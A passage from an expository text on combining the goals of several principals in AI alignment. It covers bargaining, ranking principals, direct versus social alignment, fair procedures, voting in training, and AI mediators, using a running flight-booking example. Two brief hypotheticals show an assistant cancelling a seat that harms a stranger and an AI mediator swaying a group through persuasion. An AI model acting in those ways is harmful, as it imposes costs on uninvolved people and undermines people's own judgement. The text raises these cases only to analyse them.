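A standard formula from bargaining theory picks the agreement with the largest product of the two gains. It doesn't need a common scale, because doubling all of Ben's numbers doubles the product for every plan and so doesn't change which plan is chosen. But the choice does depend on what each person would get if the talks failed. If travelling alone is worth only 0.1 to Ben, he gains from either flight. The product is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the night flight and 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225 for the evening flight. Ben now gets the flight he likes less, because he has more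 to lose if the talks fail. He also has a reason to pretend that he would happily travel alone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still prefer agreement to aggregation, if the bargaining starts from a fair position. They doubt that any company or government would build an AI that served all of humanity impartially, because its backers would expect something in return. They also think an attempt would put enormous power in a few hands. Even an impartial AI would have to estimate everyone's preferences and plan for the whole world at once, which they consider computationally hopeless. They instead want people to negotiate limited norms for each kind of AI system. Ana and Ben, for example, could agree that an assistant shouldn't lie to either of them even if they disagree about the value of sleep.

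People may fail to agree on norms too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that this often does little harm, because each side can use its own system. For example, Ana and Ben can buy separate tickets and meet at the hotel. Disagreement is more dangerous when one person's AI does serious damage to others. For those cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will have enough to lose to accept at least minimal safety standards, but they give little argument for this.

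### Ranking the principals

AI companies mostly avoid both sums and negotiations by ranking an AI's principals, as OpenAI does with its chain of command. A strict ranking is a dictatorship in Arrow's sense. If the highest principal prefers one option, the AI chooses it, and lower principals decide only what is left open. A ranking therefore never produces cycles and doesn't require anyone to compare utilities. Principals also gain nothing by exaggerating, because the strength of a preference doesn't count.

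Ranking the principals restricts the lower ones little as long as the higher ones leave most things open. The developer has no opinion on which flight Ana takes, and the travel agency may only want her to buy from the airlines it works with, so she can choose freely among their flights. But if the agency earns more from day flights, it may tell the assistant to recommend them. If Ana cares only about price, the ranking then gives her a flight worth 4 instead of 10 on the scale from her first booking, however small the agency's commission is. A developer can limit this with a rule that overrides the agency's instructions, such as a ban on hiding cheaper tickets from customers.

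A ranking of principals doesn't resolve conflicts between those of equal rank. Ana and Ben are both users, so their assistant still needs some way to choose between the night flight and the evening flight. A ranking also leaves out people who aren't principals.

### Serving the operator and serving society

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, where an AI system pursues the goals of whoever operates it, from social alignment, where it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a man called Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. The system has direct alignment because it does exactly what he wants, but it lacks social alignment because it also increases political polarisation. Mark leaves it unchanged even after he learns about the polarisation.

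The difference lies in what economists call externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who haven't agreed to them. Suppose Ana's assistant reserves a refundable seat on both flights and cancels one the night before. Ana gets more time to decide at no cost, but a stranger who wanted the canceled seat has already given up and stays home. Interviewing Ana better would only make the assistant serve her more exactly, and she may never learn that the stranger exists.

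Korinek and Balwit don't want to ban every externality, because an AI system that creates a great deal of value may be worth having even if it displaces some jobs. Ideally, its designers would weigh all the effects with a social welfare function, which gives each outcome a score for society as a whole. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's utility. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the utility of the person who is worst off. For Ana and Ben, it gives the evening flight the higher score, 0.55 to 0.2.

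One proposal relies on a partial ranking, because Arrow's theorem and ordinary disagreement make society unlikely to settle on a complete one. For example, nearly everyone may agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree about whether B is better than C. Under this proposal, a system is socially aligned if it never contradicts a ranking that people generally agree on. Human rights similarly rule some things out and leave much else open.

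A real system could meet this modest standard, but it gives no guidance on the questions that divide people. Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less, so a system serving a whole country would get fewer instructions than one serving a small community. They leave the remaining conflicts to governance, meaning laws, markets and social norms.

### Fair procedures

People who disagree about what an AI should value might still agree on how to decide. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues against trying to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if someone found it, they couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning, so they would have to impose it. He considers three ways to choose principles that people with different values could accept as fair.

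One way to combine principals' goals is to look for principles that people already support for different reasons. Human rights are the main example, since people defend them on religious, legal and practical grounds. But the most widely supported rights mostly forbid things and give little guidance on what an AI should aim for. Statements of AI ethics are a less promising source of shared principles than they seem. A review of 84 such documents found that they were converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but disagreed about what these words required. Private companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

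Gabriel also considers Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing who they are or what they believe. He thinks they would want AI to be safe and to leave room for human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst off. Harsanyi used a similar device but concluded that people would choose the highest average utility. Someone who doesn't know whether she is Ana or Ben will choose the night flight if she goes by the average (0.6 against 0.55), but the evening flight if she worries most about ending up with 0.2. The veil removes her bias towards herself, but she still has to decide how much risk to accept.

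The remaining way to combine goals is through voting and debate. Gabriel values this partly because people will have endorsed the resulting principles, which gives the principles an authority that a philosopher's argument lacks. He admits that the paradoxes of voting return when people have to choose a voting rule. Like Yudkowsky, he warns against tying AI too closely to present morality.

Conitzer and colleagues want to use such procedures in training. In one version, a jury ranks several answers to the same prompt, and an explicit voting rule combines the rankings before the reward model learns from them. In another, a model learns to predict how people with different backgrounds would rate an answer. The developers then simulate a vote among a representative sample of the people the system will affect. The system can also give several answers that together represent the main views, instead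 of one winner.

The jury has a clear advantage over ordinary training because outsiders can see the rule and argue about it. The simulated vote is cheaper, but any errors in the predictions carry over into its result. The experiments with simulated survey respondents showed that a model given only demographic facts makes people seem too much alike. Somebody also has to decide who belongs in the sample. Conitzer and colleagues suggest either selecting members to reflect the whole population, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting people choose representatives.

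Several projects have begun to ask groups of people for principles rather than for verdicts on single answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention Collective Constitutional AI, which looks for norms people agree on, and moral graph elicitation, which uses moral reflection to reconcile their values. They regard both as steps towards basing AI on shared norms, but note that the methods apply to language-based assistants and aren't yet part of a more general theory. Halpern and colleagues describe work that instead uses AI to help people decide together. Generative social choice and the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, aim to help a group find a position its members can share.

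Unlike a voting rule, a mediator of this kind can propose an option that wasn't on the ballot. If it asked Ana and Ben for their reasons, it might suggest the night flight plus a hotel room that Ben can use as soon as they land, paid for with the money they save. If that is worth 0.9 to Ana and 0.7 to Ben, both are better off than with the evening flight, and Ben does better than he could have by exaggerating his ratings.

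The mediator also gains influence by writing the proposals. AI systems have changed people's political opinions more than expert debaters could, so a group's agreement may partly reflect how well the mediator argued. To check for this, organisers could ask each member privately for their views before the discussion and again some weeks after it. They could also have a second mediator with different instructions work with a similar group. If the two groups settle on very different principles, those principles reflect the mediators more than what people want.
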